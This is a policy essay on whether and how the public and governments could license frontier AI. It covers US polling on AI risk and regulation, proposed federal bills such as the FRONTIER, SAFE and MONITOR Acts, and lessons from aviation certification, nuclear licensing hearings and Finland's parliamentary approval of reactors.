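The Statement does not define buy-in, but the Future of Life Institute had just commissioned a survey that measured it, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI" that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". The firm counted people as bought in if they wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. It found that 16% were bought in, 64% were not, and 16% were ambiguous. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence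 For Now*, by thezvi, quotes the campaign's starker version, in which 64% agree with the Statement and 5% favour the status quo.

The 64% is made up of 30% of adults who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. A scientific consensus on safety would meet the second group's condition. Together with the 16% who already support development, that group makes up half of adults. Public buy-in therefore depends partly on whether scientists reach a consensus and whether people believe it.

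A poll, a vote in a legislature, a referendum, or a citizens' panel whose members form their opinions after hearing evidence could show public buy-in. Polls are the cheapest of these but probably the weakest, because respondents may never have thought about the subject and nothing happens as a result of their answers. To stand in for consent, a decision should at least come from people who know what the proposal is and have the power to stop it.

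Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed the Statement as too vague to turn into policy. The vagueness helped bring together people who would disagree about the details, but a law would need to define superintelligence and specify who certifies the consensus.

Another objection is that scientists may not be able to agree that superintelligence is safe until someone has built it, in which case the prohibition would never end. Supporters could reply that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, or they could accept a closely supervised project as an exception. If neither would produce enough evidence, supporters should acknowledge that their principle implies a permanent prohibition.

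Critics can also object that frightened majorities might have blocked useful technologies such as vaccination. This is a good reason not to require public approval for ordinary inventions. The objection is weaker for a technology that could kill even people who refuse to use it.

### What people accept in practice

Some engineers have tried to infer from people's behaviour which risks they consent to. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, compared the deaths per hour of exposure to various activities with the money value of their benefits. He reasoned that society had gradually reached an acceptable balance between the two by trial and error. He counted smoking, skiing and hunting among the voluntary activities, and living with electric power generation among the involuntary ones.

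Starr wrote that we are "loathe to let others do unto us what we happily do to ourselves". He found that people accepted roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. By comparison, HSE's limits allow workers only ten times as much risk as the public. Starr also found that the risk people accepted rose with about the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

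These figures show what people put up with, which may be more than they would agree to, because they may not know about a danger or may be unable to avoid it. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to assess 30 activities and technologies.

The participants considered most of the existing risks too high. They saw little relationship between an activity's risk and its benefit, which is evidence against Starr's idea that society had already found the right balance between the two. They did accept higher risks from more beneficial activities. The level they considered acceptable also depended on how new, involuntary and poorly understood a risk was, and how likely it was to be fatal.

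Both studies suggest that people want stricter limits on risks they cannot choose, although the League's members were a small and unrepresentative group and Starr's factor of 1,000 is too rough to put into a law. Fischhoff and colleagues' findings also give a reason to expect that people will tolerate little catastrophic AI risk, which is new, involuntary, poorly understood and potentially fatal to everyone.

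### Support for approval before release

An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 found that 64% thought AI was moving too fast and 8% thought it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About half said the same about promoting innovation.

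People can want AI to slow down without wanting officials to approve each model. Several polls have asked more directly about regulation. The Center for AI Policy included an early one in its 2023 collection. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group, ran two others, covered in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* and Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The most recent are Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026).

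| Source | What the question proposed | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | A federal agency to regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs | 55% |
| Rutgers | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| Star-Telegram | A "formal review process" before wide release of the most advanced models | 68% |
| Transformer | Safety measures, plus approval by a government board before deployment | 73% |
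| Verasight | Federal authority to block a system "if it is found to pose a risk" | 80% |
| Verasight | Review by independent evaluators before deployment | 89% |

Support ranges from 55% to 89%. Wording cannot explain all of the difference, because the polls used different samples at different times. To measure its effect exactly, a pollster would have to randomly assign people different versions of a question. But the wording clearly matters. In the poll for Transformer, 20% of people were unsure and 7% preferred no regulation, so leaving out the unsure raises support from 73% to 91%. Verasight reported only degrees of support and opposition, which may be why its figures look so high.

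Verasight also asked about a system already "found to pose a risk", which leaves out the hardest part of the decision. Every useful technology poses some risk, and the question didn't specify how large the risk was, who found it or what people would give up. People might answer differently if the question mentioned a delayed cancer drug. A majority still supported stronger regulation in every version. This is reasonable evidence that the public would accept prior approval in principle, but weak evidence about how strict the approval should be.

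Polls on stopping AI altogether seem to conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Eight days earlier, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The wording may explain much of the difference, because "pause" sounds temporary, unlike "stop". In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved their systems safe.

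People can also agree with proposals that contradict each other. In the same survey, 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, the most popular option in that group. At least a few must therefore have supported both.

### How much risk would people tolerate?

Many Americans take the worst outcomes seriously, according to a September poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But believing that a risk exists does not determine how much of it is acceptable.

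The Future of Life Institute asked whether various dangers were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Two thirds of respondents said that human extinction was a good reason, and 23% called it a bad one. Similarly, 65% said that concentration of power was a good reason. Some respondents may have misunderstood the phrase "good reason not to develop", but the similar percentages also suggest that people were expressing general unease rather than comparing the size of each harm. The institute did not ask what chance of extinction respondents would accept in return for the benefits, so regulators cannot use the results to decide where to set a limit.

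*Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,421 people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States about 48 AI systems, including some that EU law bans and some minor tools. Participants rated all of them as moderately risky and wanted them regulated, but mostly opposed banning them. If the public judges such different systems so similarly, a survey is a poor way to decide which ones to refuse.

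Promises of benefits may not change people's minds about regulation. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults. People who expected AI to bring benefits were more willing to see it used, but this expectation did not drive their views on how to govern it. A product's popularity is therefore weak evidence that its users want it left unregulated.

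### Whom Americans trust to decide

Americans agree much less about who should regulate AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to a race with countries like China, but voters were divided over who should be in charge. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a poll from the same month that gave Republicans a small lead.

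Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) examined the question in more detail in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, using a survey of 2,000 adults conducted in March and April 2025. They first asked how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems and have "a responsible entity" oversee them. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% gave the maximum.

When asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?", respondents most often chose "none of the above". More than half of those who chose an institution picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. These were more popular than the US government alone, even though 72% of respondents rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

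Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" mainly as having no opinion. It could also mean that people distrusted every option, which would be a bigger problem for a new regulator. The question asked who should run the systems, but someone might trust a company to operate a model and still want a government agency to approve it first.

The Future of Life Institute asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked highest, followed by technology companies. Respondents who knew least about current AI systems ranked the companies first. The results suggest that a regulator would have more public support if it relied on independent scientists and kept some distance from party politics.

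Voters may also want a say. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties said the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The poll may overstate this support because few people side with billionaires in a survey, and because it was done for a group founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed.

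AI came last among the 13 issues those voters said they cared about. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from four months earlier in which 77% of respondents called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. People can consider something urgent when a pollster raises it and still vote based on the cost of living, so an election result reveals little about whether voters have agreed to a particular AI risk.

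## Licensing by a specialist agency

Few voters or members of Congress could judge whether a model's filters would stop a trained virologist from misusing it. For other dangerous technologies, legislatures have usually set the aim and left decisions about individual products to an agency with its own scientists. For example, Congress made the FAA responsible for deciding whether a new airliner is safe to fly.

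An agency can examine trade secrets, as well as test results that would be dangerous to publish. It sees every application, so it can compare developers' evidence. It also has to give reasons that a court can check, and it can update its technical rules faster than Congress can pass a law. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns that safety criteria written into a statute today would soon be wrong.

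Scientists can estimate the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic, but their training does not qualify them to decide how large a chance everyone else should accept. If Congress does not decide, the agency or the firms it relies on will. Congress also has a legal reason to be explicit, because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political significance. An agency that tried to license frontier models under an old, vague law would probably lose in court.

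### The MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER bills

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three most serious proposals for frontier models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

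Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It is a true licensing scheme because a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Independent verifiers, private bodies accredited by government, would check the developer's work. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company.

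Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

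The draft has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argued that companies should "show they've done their homework" before putting powerful systems into wide use. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

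Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte had not signed on to the new version by early December. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) details how verifiers and a blocking power could work together.

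It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a developer's duties depend on its size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell Commerce about serious incidents within 72 hours. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and would report to Commerce at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

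A bad report from the verifier would not block a model. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix the problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge the answer. The government could seek fines of up to $1 million a day from a developer that refused to hire a verifier or withheld records, but the text sets no explicit penalty for a developer that carries on after the verifier finds its safeguards inadequate.

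To stop a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to issue an emergency order:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary makes a preliminary judgement and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to respond or fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
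3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce must hold it and decide within 30 days. The government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model blocked, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.
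5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and the order normally stays in force in the meantime.

An order could cover training and internal use as well as release. It would also apply to modified copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

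The government therefore bears the burden of proof, but a fairly light one. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several kinds of incident. Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". On a natural reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could still be some way off. A judge might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

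### Compulsory tests, a ban and a court

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the national weapons laboratories and can do classified work. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but they would not have to pass the tests. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress.

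Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* discusses the bill alongside remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, but he did not endorse the bill.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, found similar limits in the blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which would require CAISI to evaluate models but give it no power to block them. The institute noted that the requirement would have little force unless CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also thought the blueprint's most important safeguard, liability for severe harms, was still only a principle and needed to be turned into a workable legal standard.

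The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and provide for permits. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems that already exist. If that is right, the definition of what is banned would matter more than the permits, because a developer with an ordinary product could need an exemption. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

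Anthropic's proposal gave the government much less power. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill in October 2026. The draft let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, and the company promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

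The figures in Anthropic's draft match those in the July FRONTIER text, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use while the case was argued in court. A judge would protect a developer from a politically motivated order better than a cabinet secretary would. But courts usually decide between opposing experts after careful argument, which is a poor way to handle a danger that may spread within days. The draft also does not fit well with the support for third-party review in Anthropic's own safety policy.

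OpenAI's position on licensing has also changed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. By December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, he and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader, were calling for standards to keep people "in control of the future". That aim is much broader than licensing each powerful model.

| | MONITOR | FRONTIER (July text) | SAFE draft | Hawley–Blumenthal | Sanders–Casar | Anthropic's draft |
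|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Release of an advanced model | Developer's size for assessments; imminent danger for orders | Internal or external deployment | Deployment of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Superintelligence or a "precursor" trait | Imminent danger |
| **Evidence** | Verifiers' checks | Verifiers' reports and the government's own findings | Tests by government evaluators | Company records and government tests | Whether the system has a banned trait | The government's case in court |
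| **Standard** | Regulator's approval | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for orders, imminent catastrophic risk | Federal safety standards | Taking part in the tests | Prohibition | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| **Decider** | New Commerce regulator | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Developer, once it has complied | Congress, through the ban | A court |
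| **Default** | No release | Release | No deployment before testing | Release after compliance | No development | Release |
| **Remedy** | Refusal | Temporary, renewable order | Blocked release or emergency halt | Daily fines | Criminal penalties | Court order |
| **Appeal** | Federal courts | Commerce hearing, then federal courts | Federal courts | Federal courts | Federal courts | Higher courts |

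### Who weighs the benefits?

The July text requires a verifier to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. The text does not define benefits or specify who must receive them, and it sets no upper limit on risk.

Suppose that a model is worth $10 billion a year to its users and has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 5,000 people. US transport officials have recently valued preventing a death at about $13 million, which makes the expected loss $650 million a year. That is far less than the model is worth, so it passes easily. Yet the yearly risk is 50 times HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills just 50 people. Commerce could issue rules to fill this gap. Otherwise, a private firm hired by the developer would decide how much danger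 everyone else should accept.

To issue an emergency order, by contrast, the Secretary needs to find only that the risk is catastrophic and imminent, and does not have to consider what people would lose without the model. A court applying Anthropic's draft would likewise look only at the harm. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR and SAFE bills in terms of danger, with no comparison to benefits. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill provides for gathering evidence and leaves Congress to weigh the risks against the benefits, while Sanders and Casar treat superintelligence as a risk that no benefit could justify.

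### What the public could do

Under the July text, the public could comment on Commerce's draft regulations, as US law generally allows for new federal rules. They could also report a serious incident and read a redacted copy of each verifier's report. Only the developer could demand a hearing on an order, and nobody could demand a hearing if the Secretary failed to issue an order.

Commenting on the rules would give the public a real chance to influence how verifiers judge every model. But respondents to such consultations are mostly companies, lobbyists and campaign groups. The general right to comment also does not cover an agency's decision on a single application, so the public would have no automatic say on a particular model under the MONITOR or SAFE bills either.

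Under the July text, state attorneys general could represent their residents by opting in to receive incident reports and verifiers' findings, and by suing developers that broke the reporting rules. The attorneys general could not block a model themselves.

### Licensing by the states

California came close to setting up its own regulator in 2024. S.B. 1047 would have banned releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he agreed with its author that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

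On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and requirements for emergency shutdown plans, KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports. Other bills introduced that day would establish independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

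Congress could make such laws unenforceable. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter of protest. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework so far, but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. The July FRONTIER text narrowed the override but would still have blocked any new state requirement that developers get certification or "other approval" before releasing a model, if the requirement aimed to reduce catastrophic risk. California therefore could not have required such a licence, even though the bill did not create a federal one. The revised version does not override stronger state laws.

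State licensing could work because California is too large a market for most AI companies to give up. But a company could then need several different approvals for one model. A federal minimum that states may exceed doesn't remove this problem, but it lets states set stricter rules if the federal regulator does too little.

### Independent verifiers and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on private inspectors for decades, because they could never employ enough engineers to inspect every part of every aircraft. The FAA authorises a manufacturer to set up a unit of its own employees to confirm, on the FAA's behalf, that many of the company's designs meet federal rules. These employees owe a duty to the FAA, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

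Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. The company added software called MCAS that could push the nose down if an external sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could set it off. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as in the original design and operate at low speeds. The FAA officials assessing the aircraft did not fully understand these changes. Boeing had also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

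A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. Faulty sensor readings had triggered the flight-control software MCAS both times. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

The FAA kept control of most certification plans at the start of the Boeing 737 MAX project, but by late 2016 it had handed nearly nine in ten of them to Boeing. Some Boeing employees were authorised to check compliance on the FAA's behalf, and a House committee found that about four in ten of those who answered an internal survey that year had felt potential undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these checkers individually, made companies disclose more about safety-critical systems and introduced penalties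 for interfering with a checker's work.

AI verifiers would be separate companies, which should make them harder to pressure than Boeing's employees. But under the July text, each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, so a verifier that lost one client might lose a fifth of the market. King expects competition to improve quality because no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive verifier, but developers may also not want a strict one.

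An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much an auditor's independence matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a different system, tested on randomly selected factories, in which auditors were assigned at random, were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

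The same changes would be easy to make to a law on AI verifiers. Commerce could assign verifiers to developers, pay them from a levy on developers and repeat some of their tests. The July text already lets the department order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, and it requires verifiers to disclose their funding. Commerce must also revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had given proper warning. But the text protects verifiers from lawsuits except where a victim can prove wilful misconduct. An honest firm may need some protection before it will risk a billion-dollar liability, but this leaves victims with almost no claim against a careless one.

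MCAS also shows that an approval can become outdated when the product changes. Under the July text, a verifier would have seven days to report that new information had undermined an earlier assessment, but it could do so only if it learned of the change. Even a developer acting in good faith might not recognise which change mattered.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry from scratch. This is a good argument for the SAFE draft's embedded evaluators, at least for the most powerful models. Supporters of private verifiers reply that private verifiers can adapt faster. In *What They're Saying* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman, who runs the pro-verifier group Fathom, argues for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable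 for real-world outcomes". Such a market works best when failures are frequent enough to reveal which verifiers are good. If the risk is a rare catastrophe, a careless verifier could have a perfect record until the catastrophe happens.

### Public hearings on nuclear plants

American nuclear law gives outsiders much more power than these AI bills do. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect can request a hearing. People living within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor have generally qualified, but they must also raise a specific objection and support it with facts or expert opinion. General opposition to nuclear power is not enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has usually assigned the case to a panel of one lawyer and two technical experts. If the panel accepts the objection, the challengers can obtain documents and present evidence,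 and the company has to prove that its plant meets the rules.

Challengers have rarely stopped a plant. In January 1984 a panel refused an operating licence for the first time, because it lacked confidence in the quality checks during construction of the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois. It approved the plant later that year, after more inspections and another hearing.

In 1997 residents of two mostly Black communities in Louisiana persuaded a licensing panel of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rule against a proposed uranium enrichment plant. The panel found that the NRC's staff had not properly examined whether racial discrimination had influenced the choice of site. The commission later overturned part of the ruling, but the company still withdrew in 1998. In 2012 opponents of a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland won because a French company owned the whole project,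 and American law forbids foreign control of a reactor.

Challengers did some of their most valuable work by bringing out information. In 1972 and 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, held hearings on its standards for emergency cooling systems, which stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its normal coolant. Scientists working with citizens' groups questioned the government's experts, several of whom turned out to have serious doubts about the standards. The commission tightened the standards at the end of 1973. An agency that worked entirely in private could have kept those doubts from the public.

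The hearings are slow and expensive, and Congress has barred the NRC from paying challengers' costs. Companies can usually afford better lawyers and more experts than challengers can. The process also favors objections that fit existing rules, which is a problem for people who think the rules themselves accept too much risk.

If AI licensing gave everyone at risk the same right to request a hearing, almost anyone on Earth would qualify, because the harm from a dangerous model could reach far beyond a 50-mile zone. Congress could instead give the right to state attorneys general and to a publicly funded advocate with a security clearance and technical staff. A full hearing on every model would take too long. But the advocate could challenge the agency's general standards, as the citizens' groups did with reactor cooling, and request a short hearing on a model clearly more dangerous than its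 predecessors.

### Keeping the agency independent

An agency is captured when it comes to serve the industry it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on companies for information or hope to work for them later. The Atomic Energy Commission had a more basic conflict, because Congress had told it both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. Congress split the two jobs between different agencies in 1974.

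All three main AI bills would recreate some of that conflict by putting the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. A separate agency could more easily refuse a product that the rest of the government wanted to succeed, and it could still use CAISI's tests. Congress could also make officials wait before taking jobs at companies they had regulated, although this would make it harder to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more.

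The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029, according to King. That is about 3% of what the smallest "very large" developer spends on AI in an average year. The July FRONTIER text left CAISI out of the verification system and let Commerce charge developers only the cost of registering them. Larger fees could pay for more testers, as fees do for drug reviewers, but Congress should fix them in advance so that a company cannot use them to bargain.

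A short-staffed regulator would delay every release under the MONITOR Act and face heavy pressure to approve models without looking closely. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would miss dangerous models, and the public might never find out.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker. The July text exempts the assessment reports that Commerce receives from freedom-of-information requests. Developers must publish their own redacted versions and explain what they removed, and Commerce can decide that they removed too much. The Secretary must also publish final orders, but not provisional ones, so the government could stop a model for 45 days without announcing it publicly, though Congress would be told within three days. The government could announce that each order exists, and give the details to a cleared public advocate, while revealing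 little to an attacker.

Political control is harder to fix. The July text gives the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time. The Secretary must consult the department's new Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. A president who favoured one company could therefore block its rival or take no action against a dangerous model. However, a court could overturn an order that lacked good reasons.

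The NRC has more legal protection. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three can belong to the same party, and the law allows the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025, however, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving any of these reasons. A month earlier, he had ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to streamline its public hearings. A similar commission for AI would make it harder for one person to control decisions quietly, because dissenting members could publish their reasons, but it could not guarantee independence from a determined president.

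The July text was also meant to stop the government from bypassing the agency. Its emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. This would be a significant change, since the government restricted two models in 2026 without a licensing system. But the rule would apply only when catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. An official might still avoid the procedure by relying on export controls or a problem with a government contract, so Congress would need to limit those powers as well.

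## Decision by elected representatives

Some countries require political authorisation for dangerous technologies, which means that elected representatives must agree that a technology or project is acceptable and worth having. They make this decision before or separately from technical licensing, in which specialists at a safety agency judge whether a particular example of the technology is safe enough.

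Nuclear engineers have no special ability to choose between reactors and wind farms. Deciding whether a country wants a plant separately from whether the plant is safe also keeps the need for power from becoming an excuse for a weak safety case. It helps to ask early whether the country wants the plant, because a company that has already spent billions on it is hard to refuse.

### Finland's "overall good of society"

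Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 requires a "decision in principle" for any power reactor with a thermal output above 50 megawatts, and for some other large nuclear facilities. The English text on Finlex, a database of Finnish law, sets out the procedure:

1. The company applies to the government. The radiation safety authority writes a preliminary safety assessment, and the host municipality and its neighbours give their opinions.
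2. The company publishes a report on the project, and the ministry holds a public meeting in the host municipality.
3. The government checks that the host municipality supports the plant. Without that support the project cannot go ahead.
4. The government decides whether the plant is "in line with the overall good of society". It weighs the benefits and drawbacks, particularly the country's need for energy, the site and the arrangements for fuel and waste.
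5. Parliament either reverses a favourable decision or leaves it in force. It cannot amend the decision.
6. The company applies for a construction licence and later an operating licence, which have their own safety requirements.

Until Parliament has voted, the company may not take steps so expensive that they would limit the politicians' freedom to refuse.

| Year | Project | Vote in Parliament | What happened next |
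|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | A fifth reactor | 107–90 against | Nobody built it |
| 2002 | A fifth reactor, Olkiluoto 3 | 107–92 in favour | Regular production began in 2023, about 14 years late |
| 2010 | Olkiluoto 4 | 120–72 in favour | The company let the permission lapse |
| 2010 | Fennovoima's first reactor | 121–71 in favour | Fennovoima chose a different design |
| 2014 | Fennovoima's new, Russian design | 115–74 in favour | Fennovoima cancelled the contract in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine |

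The 1993 vote overturned a government decision. *Finnish government approves fifth reactor parliament votes still unclear*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE, credits a campaign that pressured members of Parliament. Nine years later the cabinet was split, with ten ministers in favour, six against and two abstaining, according to Down To Earth's *Row n-gulfs Finland* (2002). The environment minister resigned after Parliament approved the reactor. In 2010 the government turned down a third application, from the energy company Fortum, so Parliament never voted on it.

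Finland's fifth reactor took 18 months to go from application to parliamentary vote, based on the dates in the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Finland*. Olkiluoto 4 took 26 months. Its owner applied in April 2008 (Finnish government, *Government decision-in-principle of 6 May 2010*, 2010), and parliament voted on 1 July 2010 (Ministry of Employment and the Economy, *Parliament approves construction of two new nuclear power plant units*, 2010).

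Parliament has now given up this vote. On 17 June 2026 it passed a new Nuclear Energy Act by 126 votes to 61 (Finnish Parliament, *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 69/2026 vp*, 2026). From 1 January 2027 the government will make the decision in principle and send Parliament a report. The ministry will decide on plants of up to 50 megawatts.

The host municipality keeps its veto, but at a later stage. The new decision in principle does not settle the site, so the municipality must give its support before a company can apply for a construction licence. The municipality also controls local planning, which gives it a second way to stop a plant.

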